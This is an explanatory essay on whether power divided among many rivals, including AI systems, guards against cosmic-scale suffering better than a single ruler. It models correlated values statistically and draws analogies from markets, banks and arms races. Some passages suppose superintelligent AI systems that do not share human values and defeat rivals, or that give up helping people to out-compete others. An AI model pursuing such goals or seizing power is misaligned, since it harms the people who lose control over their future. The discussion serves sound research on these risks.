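# Correlated values among competing powers, and when having many powers fails to protect against the worst outcomes

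## Why might many powers be safer than one?

Political thinkers have long recommended dividing power among rivals, because if no ruler can dictate to the others, no single ruler's cruelty or folly reaches everyone. Researchers who study the long-term future ask whether a civilisation with very advanced technology, perhaps spread over many planets, would likewise be safer under several competing powers than under one supreme authority. A statistical argument for several powers is that the values of many rulers, taken together, should be less extreme than the values of one. This holds only if the rulers' values vary independently, and there are serious arguments that rivalry pushes competitors towards the same values, including bad ones.

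In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. The definition is deliberately broad and covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A singleton may also contain many people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. In a multipolar world, by contrast, several powers compete and none can dictate to the rest. These powers may be states, companies or AI systems, and their number matters. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on what a world of many AI systems would look like, distinguishes an oligopoly of a few systems from a "fully diluted" world of almost countless ones, which would behave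 more like a market or an evolving population than like a contest among known players.

The outcomes at issue are worse than ordinary tyranny. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), by Max Daniel, defines an s-risk (short for suffering risk) as the risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly more than Earth has seen so far. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, guesses that such outcomes are much less likely than human extinction, but concedes that this is hard to know because so few people study them.

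In *A typology of s-risks*, Tobias Baumann (2018) sorts these risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental suffering is a by-product of an efficient method that an agent uses to pursue some other goal. Factory farming is an example, though it falls several orders of magnitude short of an s-risk. Agential suffering is created on purpose, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat. Natural suffering, such as that of wild animals, arises without any powerful agent, and would amount to an s-risk if it turned out to be common on many planets. The number of powers has little to do with how natural suffering begins, though it may affect whether anybody relieves it. Agential suffering is the most serious of the three for the choice between one power and many, because an agent that aims at suffering will look for ways to produce more, whereas one that merely tolerates it may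 stop causing it once a painless method becomes more efficient.

A power can cause suffering on this scale either because it gives no weight to the suffering of others (indifferent values) or because it wants to inflict it (cruel values). The term "harsh values" covers both, though they tend to lead to different outcomes.

### The argument from diversification

The statistical case for many powers goes like this:

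1. Nobody can know in advance what values a ruler will turn out to have, so a ruler's values resemble a random draw from a range that runs from humane to cruel.
2. Under a singleton, one draw settles the use of all the power in the world.
3. In a multipolar world there are many draws, and the world gets something like their average, each power counting in proportion to its strength.
4. The average of many draws is rarely extreme, because the cruel ones come mixed with the rest.
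5. A multipolar world is therefore less likely than a singleton to turn wholly to cruelty.

In *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a version of this argument about superintelligent AI. They suppose that each new system has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 90 per cent chance that it doesn't share those values. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will almost certainly share those values, because the average of many independent draws settles close to the underlying probability (the law of large numbers). They tentatively prefer the large population, since even a minority can join coalitions and bargain, but they add that persistent warfare among the systems could cancel the benefit.

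The same calculation applies to cruelty. Suppose, for illustration, that any given ruler has a one-in-ten chance of being cruel. With a single ruler, the chance that a cruel ruler controls everything is also one in ten. With ten equally strong rulers whose values vary independently, the chance that most of them are cruel is about one in 7,000, and the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. The true figure for any one ruler may be far lower than one in ten. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls the deliberate creation of suffering an unlikely goal for any given agent, though it also describes several ways an agent could come to have it.

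However, dividing power does not change how much of it ends up in cruel hands on average, which is a tenth whether there is one ruler or ten. *The value of moral diversity*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes the matching point about good values. Past a certain number, extra powerholders bring the result closer to its expected value without raising that value. If suffering were proportional to the share of power in cruel hands, ten rulers would cause as much expected suffering as one. Dividing power would replace a one-in-ten chance of a wholly cruel world with a roughly two-in-three chance of a partly cruel one. Division reduces the expected harm only if a cruel ruler with all the power does more than ten times the damage of a cruel ruler with a tenth of it.

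Bostrom gives some reasons to think many powers might be safer than one. When one state among many goes bad, others may overtake it, invade it or intervene in it. Some of its people can leave. Techniques and discoveries arrive from elsewhere, and the example of better-run societies can inspire reform or revolution. With a singleton, Bostrom writes, "all the eggs are in one basket," and none of this would happen if it went bad.

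These checks weaken when each power is safe behind its own borders. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* warns that strong defences could let every power do as it liked inside its own territory, with nobody able to deter it. The same post lists strongly diverging values as a separate danger, because a wider spread makes it more likely that somebody's values are very bad. Forethought considers a similar worry about "destroyers", rare actors who would ruin the future for everyone if they could. It makes what it calls a wild guess that between one person in ten thousand and one in a hundred million is a destroyer. In one of its models based on that guess, adding powerholders stops helping at around 10,000. Forethought also thinks it fairly unlikely that a lone actor could do so much damage. But a cruel power that is secure from outside interference could inflict suffering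 on people in its own territory even if it couldn't wreck the whole world.

Variety may also do little good if none of the powers has humane values. Imagine ten indifferent powers that divide the accessible universe among them, each with a different project and each using suffering minds as labour. Their aims differ widely, but the labourers are no better off than they would be under one indifferent ruler. Rivalry might soften such a world, as many people feel it would, perhaps by stopping each power from pursuing its project to the limit or by forcing compromises. But a compromise reflects what the parties want, and none of these parties wants the suffering to stop. To make a persuasive case for many powers, advocates have to explain how contact between them would help those who have no power.

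### The premise of independence

The five steps depend on an unstated premise, that the draws are independent. Values are correlated to the degree that learning one power has harsh values raises the probability that the others do too. If the ten rulers always had the same values, the chance of a wholly cruel world would be one in ten rather than one in ten billion. With weaker correlation, having ten rulers would still give some protection.

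The checks that Bostrom describes also require the powers to differ from one another. Emigrants need somewhere better to go, reformers need a better example to point to, and an invasion doesn't rescue people from a cruel state if the invader is also cruel.

Even those who have argued for many powers, or modelled the case for them, leave open whether those powers would hold different values. Forethought assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as two randomly chosen living people do, and calls this a major limitation, since a small group that seized power would probably be close-knit and of similar background. Bostrom goes further and allows that a singleton could form by convergence alone, because if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same goals, they would together count as one agency. He also suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep an internal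 ecology of different societies, as insurance against going wrong. Together, these two remarks imply that the variety of values need not match the number of rulers, since a single authority might shelter many different values while a hundred sovereign powers might hold nearly the same ones.

Powers with similar values can still be in conflict. Two warlords who each want supremacy for themselves have the same kind of values but incompatible goals. They would keep fighting rather than form a singleton, yet a prisoner could expect the same treatment from both. A world of such rulers would suffer the harms of conflict without the protection that having many powers is supposed to provide.

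### How powers come to resemble each other

Scholars who compare societies face a version of this problem, because they need to know how many independent cases they have. Bromham (2018), in *Parasites and politics*, describes three reasons why societies are not separate data points: they descend from common ancestors, they lie near each other, and the variables under study are entangled. Rival powers may be correlated for roughly parallel reasons, because they share an origin, imitate each other, or face the same competitive pressure.

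The simplest reason competing powers might have similar values is a shared origin. *Shared cultural ancestry predicts the global diffusion of democracy* notes that nations can inherit norms, values and institutions through cultural lineages, so close cultural relatives have more in common. Members of a junta who all came from one military academy would be alike for the same reason, and rival AI systems copied from a single original would be an extreme case.

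Imitation, whether willing or forced, spreads values between powers that started with different ones. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives as examples the abolition of slavery in many countries under British pressure and the long history of religious conversion by conquest. Values might spread more directly among AIs. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* raises the possibility that AI systems would exchange parts of their internal workings, as bacteria swap genes, and that this could make them more alike.

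Competition can make powers alike even if they have no common ancestry and never copy one another, because the same conditions reward the same traits. This can happen by selection, when less competitive powers disappear, or by adaptation, when they change to survive. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* predicts that AI systems that devote part of their effort to helping people will settle space more slowly than systems that devote everything to expansion, and so will end up with less of it. It argues that even if most systems begin with good values, competition could push them to give those values up or lose out to others that never had them. Competition may also favour humane values. One explanation that Forethought considers for the spread of liberal and egalitarian views is that societies holding them do better economically in an industrial age, though it adds that such a trend could end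 once human labour lost its economic value.

Competition poses a special problem for the diversification argument because dividing power creates it. A shared origin can also make powers alike, but it would do the same to one ruler's successors, and people who wanted variety could look for powers with different histories. A singleton has no rivals at its own level, whereas each power added to a multipolar world gives the others one more competitor to keep up with. Dividing power may therefore correlate the powers' values, which the argument needs to be independent.

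Competitive pressure can weaken the protection in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is common drift, in which competition makes every ruler more likely to be cruel. Suppose everyone knew exactly how strongly competition favours cruelty, and that it raised each ruler's chance of being cruel from one in ten to five in ten. The rulers could still vary independently, but the odds would be worse for all of them. The second is correlation, which arises because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. If one power turns cruel, that is evidence that the pressure is strong, and so a reason to expect the same of the others.

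### Values and conduct

Competition may also change what a power does without changing its terminal values, the things it wants for their own sake. A government that hates hurting anyone may build terrible weapons because its rival has them. The weapons then have only instrumental value to it, meaning that it wants them only as a means. Baumann's account of incidental suffering includes such agents. Some of those who cause this suffering are indifferent to it, while others would prefer a painless alternative but are unwilling to sacrifice anything for it. The more intense the competition, the more a power gives up by acting on such scruples.

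Forethought uses the history of Mormon polygamy to show that pressure to conform outwardly can eventually change what people believe. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the United States government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, until then a defining practice of the faith. Most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy.

Whether powers behave harshly only because their rivals do, or because their terminal values have changed, may matter little to the victims while a rivalry lasts, but it greatly affects what happens later. Powers that are only responding to their rivals have a reason to welcome an enforceable agreement to stop, and would probably behave better after a peace or a victory. If their terminal values have changed, they would carry on even with no rival left to fear, and might resist an agreement that would once have suited them.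 Outsiders mostly see conduct. When every government in an arms race builds the same weapons, outsiders can tell that the rivals are acting alike, but they need other evidence, such as how the governments behave once the danger has eased, to conclude that the rivals have come to want the same things.

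## How much protection is left when values are correlated?

Rival powers with correlated values still give some of the protection that independent powers would, and a short calculation gives the amount. Suppose that n equally strong powers each have a score for how harsh their values are, drawn from the same distribution with variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). Any two scores have the same correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the powers vary independently and 1 if their scores are always equal. If the world gets the average of the scores, the risk of an extreme result depends largely on the variance of that average.

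The variance of a sum equals the variances of its members added together, plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Here there are n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each with a covariance of ρσ². The sum of the scores therefore has a variance of nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². The average is the sum divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², so:

variance of the average = σ²/n + ρσ²(n − 1)/n = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

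The variance falls towards zero as n grows if the powers are independent, because ρ is then zero. If they are correlated, adding more powers shrinks only the (1 − ρ)/n term and leaves the ρ term unchanged.

The result is easier to grasp as an effective number of independent powers. A group of m independent powers has a variance of σ²/m, and setting this equal to the formula above gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from one household, whose answers tend to be alike. If ρ is 0.3, ten powers count as 2.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise the effective number above about 3.3, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as n grows. Making the existing powers less alike would therefore add much more protection than creating new ones. Going from ten powers to a hundred would raise the effective number by little more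 than 0.5, whereas lowering ρ from 0.3 to 0.1 with ten powers would nearly double it, to 5.3.

Decision analysts found a similar limit when they studied how much people learn from consulting several experts whose errors are related. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the ceiling on that number tends to be "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) builds on their result to calculate how much one more expert adds when that expert's views are correlated with the panel's. If ten rival powers had values with a correlation of 0.3, adding an eleventh would raise the effective number of independent powers from 2.70 to 2.75.

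All this assumes the powers are equally strong. If one holds half of all power and nine others split the rest equally, the ten count as only 3.6 even when their values are independent, and as about 2 when the correlation is 0.3.

Powers that differ can also fail to protect against each other's bad turns. *Diversification Preferences and Risk Attitudes* (He, Liu and Wang, 2026) discusses pairs of investments that are comonotonic, meaning that one never does better in circumstances where the other does worse. The two may pay very different amounts, yet they don't hedge each other. The result that a mixture of them falls below only one time in a hundred is the weighted average of the corresponding results for each alone. Similarly, two rulers might differ in how harsh they are but turn harsher in the same circumstances. Dividing power equally between them would then give a worst case halfway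 between their separate worst cases, with no extra benefit from having two.

Correlation could also be negative, for instance if one power's cruelty made its neighbours recoil from cruelty. This would protect better than independence does. However, *Ex. 15.1*, a worked solution to a textbook exercise, explains that ρ can't fall below −1/(n − 1), because a variance can't be negative. Two powers can be perfect opposites, but the lowest correlation that ten powers can all share is about −0.11.

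### Ten powers under a common pressure

Variance measures the spread of outcomes, but not the chance of a particular outcome, such as every power being harsh. In the earlier example, ten equally strong rulers each had a 10 per cent chance of being cruel. If that 10 per cent now covers indifference as well, and the rulers' values vary independently, the chance that at least half are harsh is 0.16 per cent.

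Now suppose that there is a one-in-ten chance of some common pressure, such as an arms race. Each power has an 82 per cent chance of being harsh if the pressure arises and a 2 per cent chance if it doesn't, and in either case the powers turn out harsh or not independently of one another. Any one power's overall chance of being harsh is still 10 per cent, because 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.10. But the chance that at least half are harsh is now about 10 per cent, roughly sixty times higher than before, since that outcome is almost certain under the pressure and almost impossible without it. The chance that all ten are harsh is 0.1 × 0.82¹⁰, or about 1.4 per cent. The chance that at least one is harsh falls from 65 per cent to 26 per cent.

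| Outcome | One ruler | Ten independent powers | Ten powers, possible common pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is harsh | 10% | 65% | 26% |
| At least half are harsh | 10% | 0.16% | 10% |
| All are harsh | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 1.4% |
| Average share of power in harsh hands | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Correlation makes a wholly harsh world more likely and a single harsh power less likely because it concentrates the same average number of harsh powers in fewer worlds. One power in ten is harsh on average, with or without the correlation. When the powers are independent, a world that has any harsh powers has 1.5 of them on average. Under the possible common pressure, such worlds are rarer but have 3.8 harsh powers on average.

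The pressure in this example produces a correlation of 0.64 between any two powers, so the ten count as about 1.5 independent ones. Given that one power has turned harsh, the probability that the pressure is at work is 82 per cent, and the probability that each of the others is harsh rises from 10 to 68 per cent.

A different process could produce the same correlation but a different chance of the worst outcome. Suppose there is a 64 per cent chance that all ten powers inherit their values from one founder, who has a 10 per cent chance of being harsh, and a 36 per cent chance that their values develop independently. The correlation is again 0.64 and the effective number about 1.5. But the chance that all ten are harsh is now 6.4 per cent, more than four times as high as under the common pressure, while the chance that at least half are harsh is lower, at about 6.5 per cent. So the chance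 of a wholly harsh world depends on what makes the powers alike as well as on how alike they are.

### How harm grows with the number of harsh powers

Whether correlation is bad depends on how much harm harsh powers can do when only some powers are harsh. If harm is proportional to the share of power that harsh powers hold, neither correlation nor dividing power changes the expected harm.

Perhaps harsh powers can do great damage only when they are in the majority, because until then the others can restrain them or take in refugees. In that case ten independent powers are about sixty times safer than one ruler. But ten powers whose values are correlated by the common pressure are about as dangerous as one ruler, with a 10 per cent chance of disaster either way.

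The order reverses if one harsh power is enough to cause disaster, as it might be if a cruel government could torture people on a vast scale inside borders that nobody could breach. Ten independent powers are then the most dangerous arrangement, with a 65 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 26 per cent for ten correlated powers and 10 per cent for a single ruler. On these numbers, someone mainly worried about the rare sadist should prefer correlated powers to independent ones, and a single power to either.

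An intermediate case may be closer to how most people picture the problem. Suppose harm rises with the square of the share of the world under harsh rule, so that a world half under harsh rule suffers a quarter as much as one entirely under it. Ten independent powers would then cause 19 per cent of the expected harm of a single ruler, and ten powers under the possible common pressure would cause 71 per cent. Dividing power still reduces expected harm in the correlated case, but by much less than when the powers are independent.

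### Correlation and common drift

The ten-power example keeps each power's chance of being harsh at 10 per cent to isolate the effect of correlation. Common drift raises that chance for every power, and the effective number of actors does not reflect the increase. Suppose everybody knows that competition gives each power a 99 per cent chance of being harsh. The powers' values are then uncorrelated, so the effective number of actors is ten. The share of power in harsh hands hardly varies, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and there is a 90 per cent chance that all ten powers are harsh. Diversification keeps the result close to the average, which in this case is terrible.

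It's possible to see drift and correlation side by side by writing q for the chance that a power turns harsh under whatever pressure actually exists. The average of q is the expected share of power in harsh hands, and drift raises it. The variance of the harsh share has two parts:

variance of the harsh share = (average of q(1 − q))/n + variance of q

The part divided by n comes from chance differences between powers that face the same pressure, and it shrinks as the number of powers grows. Adding powers doesn't reduce the variance of q, which comes from uncertainty about the pressure itself. In the ten-power example, this uncertainty accounts for about 95 per cent of the total variance.

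The correlation would therefore disappear for an observer who learned that the common pressure was at work. That observer would see ten powers varying independently, each with an 82 per cent chance of being harsh. The knowledge would be useful, but nobody would be safer until somebody weakened the pressure.

Drift also changes the comparison between ten powers and one. If the common pressure could never arise, each power would have a 2 per cent chance of being harsh, and the chance that at least half of them were harsh would be less than one in a million. The possibility of the pressure raises all these risks, including the chance that at least one power is harsh, which rises from 18 per cent to 26 per cent. If rivalry creates the pressure, a singleton would escape it, and the fair comparison would be between a singleton with a 2 per cent chance of being harsh and ten powers with a 10 per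 cent chance that at least half are harsh.

That comparison understates the risk from a singleton if harsh people are more likely to become sole rulers. Forethought notes that many ways of concentrating power, such as coups, tend to select bad rulers. The winner of a contest for supreme power may also have gone through more competitive pressure than anyone else. If the winner had a 10 per cent chance of being harsh, the singleton would lose its advantage over the ten powers.

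### How many powerholders would be best?

In *The value of moral diversity* (2026), Forethought tries to estimate how many powerholders would give the best chance of a near-ideal future. The argument from diversification is about avoiding great harm rather than achieving great good, but the statistics are much the same in both cases.

The basic model has three types of powerholder. Bodhisattvas, a term borrowed from Buddhism, are strongly motivated to pursue the correct values and want to fill as much of the universe as they can with flourishing beings. Rivals also want as much of the universe as they can get, but for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched wilderness. Easygoers, who make up the great majority, want a pleasant life for people in our own galaxy and don't care much about the rest of the universe.

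Forethought imagines an auction of the resources of space. The easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies and leave the distant ones cheap, so bodhisattvas and rivals divide those between them. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal resources, the future achieves B/(R + B) of its possible value.

A small group of powerholders will probably include no bodhisattvas or rivals, and each additional powerholder is another chance of including a bodhisattva. Once the group is large enough that the rare types are likely to be present, the expected fraction levels off at p/(p + q), where p is now the proportion of people who are bodhisattvas and q the proportion who are rivals, and adding more powerholders only reduces the variance. If p and q are both one in 10,000, the expected fraction is about 1 per cent with a hundred powerholders, 9 per cent with a thousand and 43 per cent with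 10,000, and it cannot exceed 50 per cent.

The best number depends heavily on how rare bodhisattvas are, which Forethought estimates by multiplying three guesses:

- Between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people are committed enough to devote most of their resources to doing good.
- Between 10 and 50 per cent of those would reflect in the right way.
- Between 1 and 100 per cent of those would start from the right intuitions.

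Together these give a range from one person in four to one in a million. If rivals are about as rare as bodhisattvas, adding powerholders keeps helping until there are somewhere between 100,000 and a million of them. If more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals, a few dedicated bodhisattvas can't achieve much.

Forethought has a separate model for worlds where most people want vast resources for their own projects. Suppose each person values a unit of some shared good at a fraction m of a unit spent on their own project. If N people agree to contribute one unit each, each gives up one unit and gets back the equivalent of mN, so the bargain is worthwhile only if N is at least 1/m. A good that people value at a thousandth of their own projects therefore needs at least a thousand contributors. Forethought guesses that m is between one in a million and 1, which again makes extra powerholders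 useful up to about a million. Preventing cruelty might be such a good, if almost every powerholder mildly disliked cruelty. Some resemblance between powers would then help, because the bargain depends on a shared preference.

Powerholders may also improve each other's values. Rulers who have equals may have to answer serious objections that a dictator surrounded by flatterers would rarely hear. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from going from one powerholder to somewhere between ten and a hundred. Adding more powerholders, up to about 10,000, also raises the chance that somebody will search widely for moral insights that the others have missed. If such arguments led rulers to agree on better values, their values would become more correlated and the world would be better.

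The model also includes destroyers, and the presence of even one reduces the value of the future to zero. Overall, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million. It warns that this result is very sensitive to its guesses, and that considerations outside the models, such as the unfairness of concentrated power, probably favour a higher number.

The model needs some changes to cover the worst outcomes, because its lowest value is zero and a future full of deliberately inflicted suffering would be much worse than an empty one. If a destroyer could bring about that kind of future, each additional powerholder would carry a greater risk, and the best number of powerholders would be lower. The auction could also let a few cruel powerholders who wanted distant galaxies get a large share of them while the easygoers did nothing to stop it, so the outcome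 might be far from the average of the rulers' values.

All these estimates treat powerholders as no more alike than people picked at random, a limitation that Forethought acknowledges. It guesses that the problem is milder for broad groups, such as everyone who owns capital, than for small ones, but judging by the effective number of actors, it could be serious even for thousands of powerholders. For example, 10,000 powerholders might form a hundred blocs of a hundred members each, with identical values within each bloc and independent values across blocs. The average correlation between two powerholders is then only about 0.01, yet the 10,000 are equivalent to just 100 independent ones. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the chance that the group includes at least one drops from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance that it includes a destroyer falls for the same reason. A government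 that wanted the benefits of 10,000 different outlooks might therefore need far more than 10,000 powerholders.

### Correlation in financial markets

Nobody has measured how closely the values of rival powers are correlated. Investors have long faced a similar problem, because spreading money across several countries protects them only if the countries' markets don't all fall at once. Correlations between national stock markets are ordinarily modest. Between 1959 and 1996, monthly returns in the United States had a correlation of 0.52 with those in Britain and 0.27 with those in Japan, low enough that diversification would seem to offer investors substantial protection.

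Longin and Solnik (2001), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, tested whether stock markets in different countries are more correlated during large falls and rises. Measured correlation can differ between turbulent and calm months even when the relationship between two markets hasn't changed. For example, suppose two markets have a constant correlation of 0.50 and returns that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If an analyst separates the months with large movements in one market from the months with small ones, the correlation is 0.62 in the turbulent months and 0.21 in the calm ones. To account for this effect, Longin and Solnik examined large falls and large rises separately and compared each with what a normal distribution would produce.

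Under a normal distribution, the more extreme two results in the same direction are, the less correlated they are. If two quantities have an overall correlation of 0.80, their correlation is 0.48 among results more than one standard deviation from the mean and 0.14 among results more than four standard deviations from it. If harsh values followed this pattern, powers that were very similar in ordinary times could still be almost independent at the extremes.

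Large rises in stock markets are about as correlated as a normal distribution predicts, but large falls are much more correlated. In the working-paper version, Longin and Solnik (2000) report that the correlation between the American and British markets was 0.19 for rises of more than ten percentage points above the average month, close to the 0.21 expected from a normal distribution, and 0.68 for falls of more than ten points. Across the four pairs of countries, the correlation averaged 0.51 for large falls and 0.12 for large rises, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four. The crash of October 1987 doesn't explain the result by itself, since the British market alone had 19 months with falls that large.

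Later work has confirmed that markets tend to suffer extreme falls together. *Dependence Structure and Extreme Comovements in International Equity and Bond Markets* models this as a switch between a normal regime, in which markets are linked as strongly when they rise as when they fall, and another in which they are not. The ten-power example is similar in that the powers seem independent for long stretches, but in a rare state most of them turn harsh together.

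Share prices are a loose analogy for values. Traders can sell in every country within minutes, while a government's values usually take years to change, and markets may fall together for reasons, such as panic selling, that don't closely apply to states. Still, the finding suggests that someone who measured how much governments differed during a long peace might greatly overestimate how much they would differ in a desperate arms race.

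### Why prudent banks grow alike

Banks can become more correlated by trying to be safe. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) used a theoretical model to show that diversification makes each bank less likely to fail but makes banks more likely to fail together.

Suppose one bank lends only to farmers and another only to shipowners. Each year, each type of loan independently has a 10 per cent chance of losing 40 per cent of its value and a 20 per cent chance of losing 20 per cent. A bank fails if it loses 30 per cent or more, so each bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. If each bank instead puts half its money into each type of loan, it fails only when one type loses 40 per cent and the other also loses money, so its chance of failing drops to 5 per cent. But the two banks now hold the same loans and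 always fail together, so the chance that both fail rises from 1 per cent to 5 per cent.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the harm function, as it does with harsh powers. The chance that at least one bank fails has fallen from 19 per cent to 5 per cent, which is a clear improvement if a double failure is only twice as bad as a single one. Wagner concludes that if a collapse of the whole system brings extra costs, full diversification is no longer desirable, and the best amount of it may be very small. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, by Nicholas Beale and colleagues, similarly finds that if the regulator cares especially about avoiding many failures at once, the distribution of assets that suits each bank differs from the one that best protects the system. The Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) drew the practical lesson that making individual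 banks safer may make the whole system more dangerous.

Banks have little reason to correct this by themselves. In the model of *Inefficient diversification*, each bank has an incentive to hold a diversified portfolio, while depositors bear the added risk of joint failures. There is some evidence that large banks have become more alike by moving beyond their traditional activities (Wagner 2008, *The homogenization of the financial system and financial crises*).

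Competing powers could make the same mistake with their institutions. A government that copied the constitution of its most successful neighbour might well lower its risk of falling under a cruel ruler. But if every government did this, they would all share that constitution's weaknesses, and a demagogue who found a way around the constitution in one country would show others how to do it everywhere else.

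## Do arms races make rival powers alike?

A government that is slow to copy a rival's weapons may lose a war or its independence, while it can usually take its time over copying a neighbour's constitution. Arms races are therefore a natural place to look for competition that makes powers alike. They can begin even between states that want nothing from each other.

### Why peaceful states build weapons

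In 1950 the political scientist John Herz used the term "security dilemma" for a vicious circle among groups that have no authority above them. Each group fears attack and gathers power to protect itself, which makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains why the problem is worse between states than between neighbours. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but between the world wars, a British navy large enough to protect the country's shipping also threatened every other country with a coast.

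The simplest model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to arm, and each ranks the four possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A's ranking comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A does better by arming, because it gains an advantage (4 rather than 3). If B arms, A still does better by arming, because it avoids being helpless (2 rather than 1). B reasons the same way, so both arm and get their third choice, although both would have preferred mutual restraint.

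In this version each state would like to take advantage of the other. Jervis shows that an arms race can happen even when neither does. In the stag hunt, which he takes from Rousseau, hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Applied to arms, mutual restraint is each state's first choice, worth 4 to each, while arming alone is worth only 3. A state will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too.

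How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose the numbers are amounts rather than rankings, and p is the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back then has an average value of 4p + 1(1 − p), and arming has an average value of 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better if p is above 50 per cent. If an unarmed state faces conquest, and that outcome is worth −8 instead of 1, p has to be above about 91 per cent. The risk of conquest may therefore lead two governments that would never start a war to build the same arsenals as two that want one.

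Officials may also overlook the option of restraint. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and on that basis favoured building. It left out the case in which neither built one.

Dividing power more finely could make the problem worse. Jervis expects a world of small states to suffer more from the security dilemma than a world of large ones, because small states are easier to destroy. He also points out that losing its independence harms a state less if the winner shares its culture or ideology, so extreme differences in values intensify the conflict. The variety that is supposed to protect the world, according to the argument from diversification, therefore also gives rivals a stronger reason to arm.

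Jervis thinks the pressure varies. It is weaker for a state that could survive a surprise attack, which can wait to see what its rival does, and weaker for every state when defence is easier than attack. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues instead that great powers are always caught in the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. The pressure on rival powers would act mainly as common drift if Rosato is right, because it would be close to certain. If Jervis is right, its strength is uncertain, and that uncertainty would correlate the rivals' conduct.

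### Competition and sameness

The games above take as given what each state wants and how it governs itself. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that rivalry makes states more alike for two reasons. The first is competition. States that fall behind suffer, so they imitate the most successful ones, as the armies of continental Europe imitated the Prussian general staff after Prussia defeated Austria and France. The second is socialisation. A state that wants to deal with others has to adopt their customs. The Bolsheviks took power in 1917 expecting world revolution to make diplomacy unnecessary, but within five years their envoys were negotiating at an international conference in much the same way as other countries' envoys.

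Waltz was explaining how states behave towards each other, and his examples don't show that rulers come to want the same things. The Soviet government learned ordinary diplomacy without giving up its plans for Soviet society.

In a 2015 article on technological determinism, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a broader version that he called military-economic adaptationism. On this view, people may be free to choose how to organise their society around a new technology, but military and economic competition works against arrangements that leave a society poorer or weaker. Over time this confines technology and society to a narrow set of paths. Dafoe limits the claim, mainly by scale. Competition has much more influence across many countries and several centuries than it does on how one country uses a technology over ten years, which politics and accident may largely decide.

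Isolation can suspend the process. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns was closed to most foreigners and at peace for over two centuries, and its gunmakers made few advances in that time. Its rulers could no longer safely neglect weapons after American warships arrived in 1853.

Rapid change can also delay this convergence. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, observes that selection needs time to act on institutions, and that recent technology has changed too fast for the most competitive ones to take over everywhere. Modern countries can therefore keep policies that make them less competitive, such as regulating nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels. Assadi warns that this freedom might disappear if technological progress slowed or stopped. Competition would then have enough time to produce an evolutionary future, in which competitive pressures lead somewhere almost no one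 would have chosen.

### From weapons to values

An arms race could, in stages, lead rival powers to share harsh values. States copy each other's weapons, then the institutions that support those weapons, and the people who live under those institutions come to think differently. The evidence is weaker for each successive stage.

States do copy technology under threat. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied two centuries of technology adoption and found that countries adopt new technologies faster when world power is less concentrated. They attribute this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion by countries that adopt the technology first. The finding, which covers technology in general, suggests that dividing power speeds up copying.

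Institutions spread less reliably. In the nineteenth century the Western powers threatened both Japan and China. Japan's Meiji government responded with national conscription, a reformed land tax and compulsory schooling, while China's Qing rulers bought modern guns and ships but changed the state itself much less. Koyama and colleagues (2018) explain the difference partly by size. They argue that an outside threat gives a small country a clear reason to centralise but pulls a very large one in several directions. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, give more weight to the ruling elites' beliefs. On either account, the same threat produced two different kinds of state for decades. China suffered heavily for falling behind, as Waltz would expect, and lost a war to Japan in 1895. Yet the Qing dynasty lasted until a revolution brought it down in 1912.

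Britain shows how preparing for war can change a country proud of its liberties. The British had long seen conscription as a continental practice, but Parliament introduced it in 1916, dropped it after the war and brought it back in the spring of 1939, before the next war had started. In 1911, during the naval race with Germany and a scare about German spies, Parliament rushed through an Official Secrets Act. Its sweeping ban on leaks lasted until 1989, decades after the German threat had passed.

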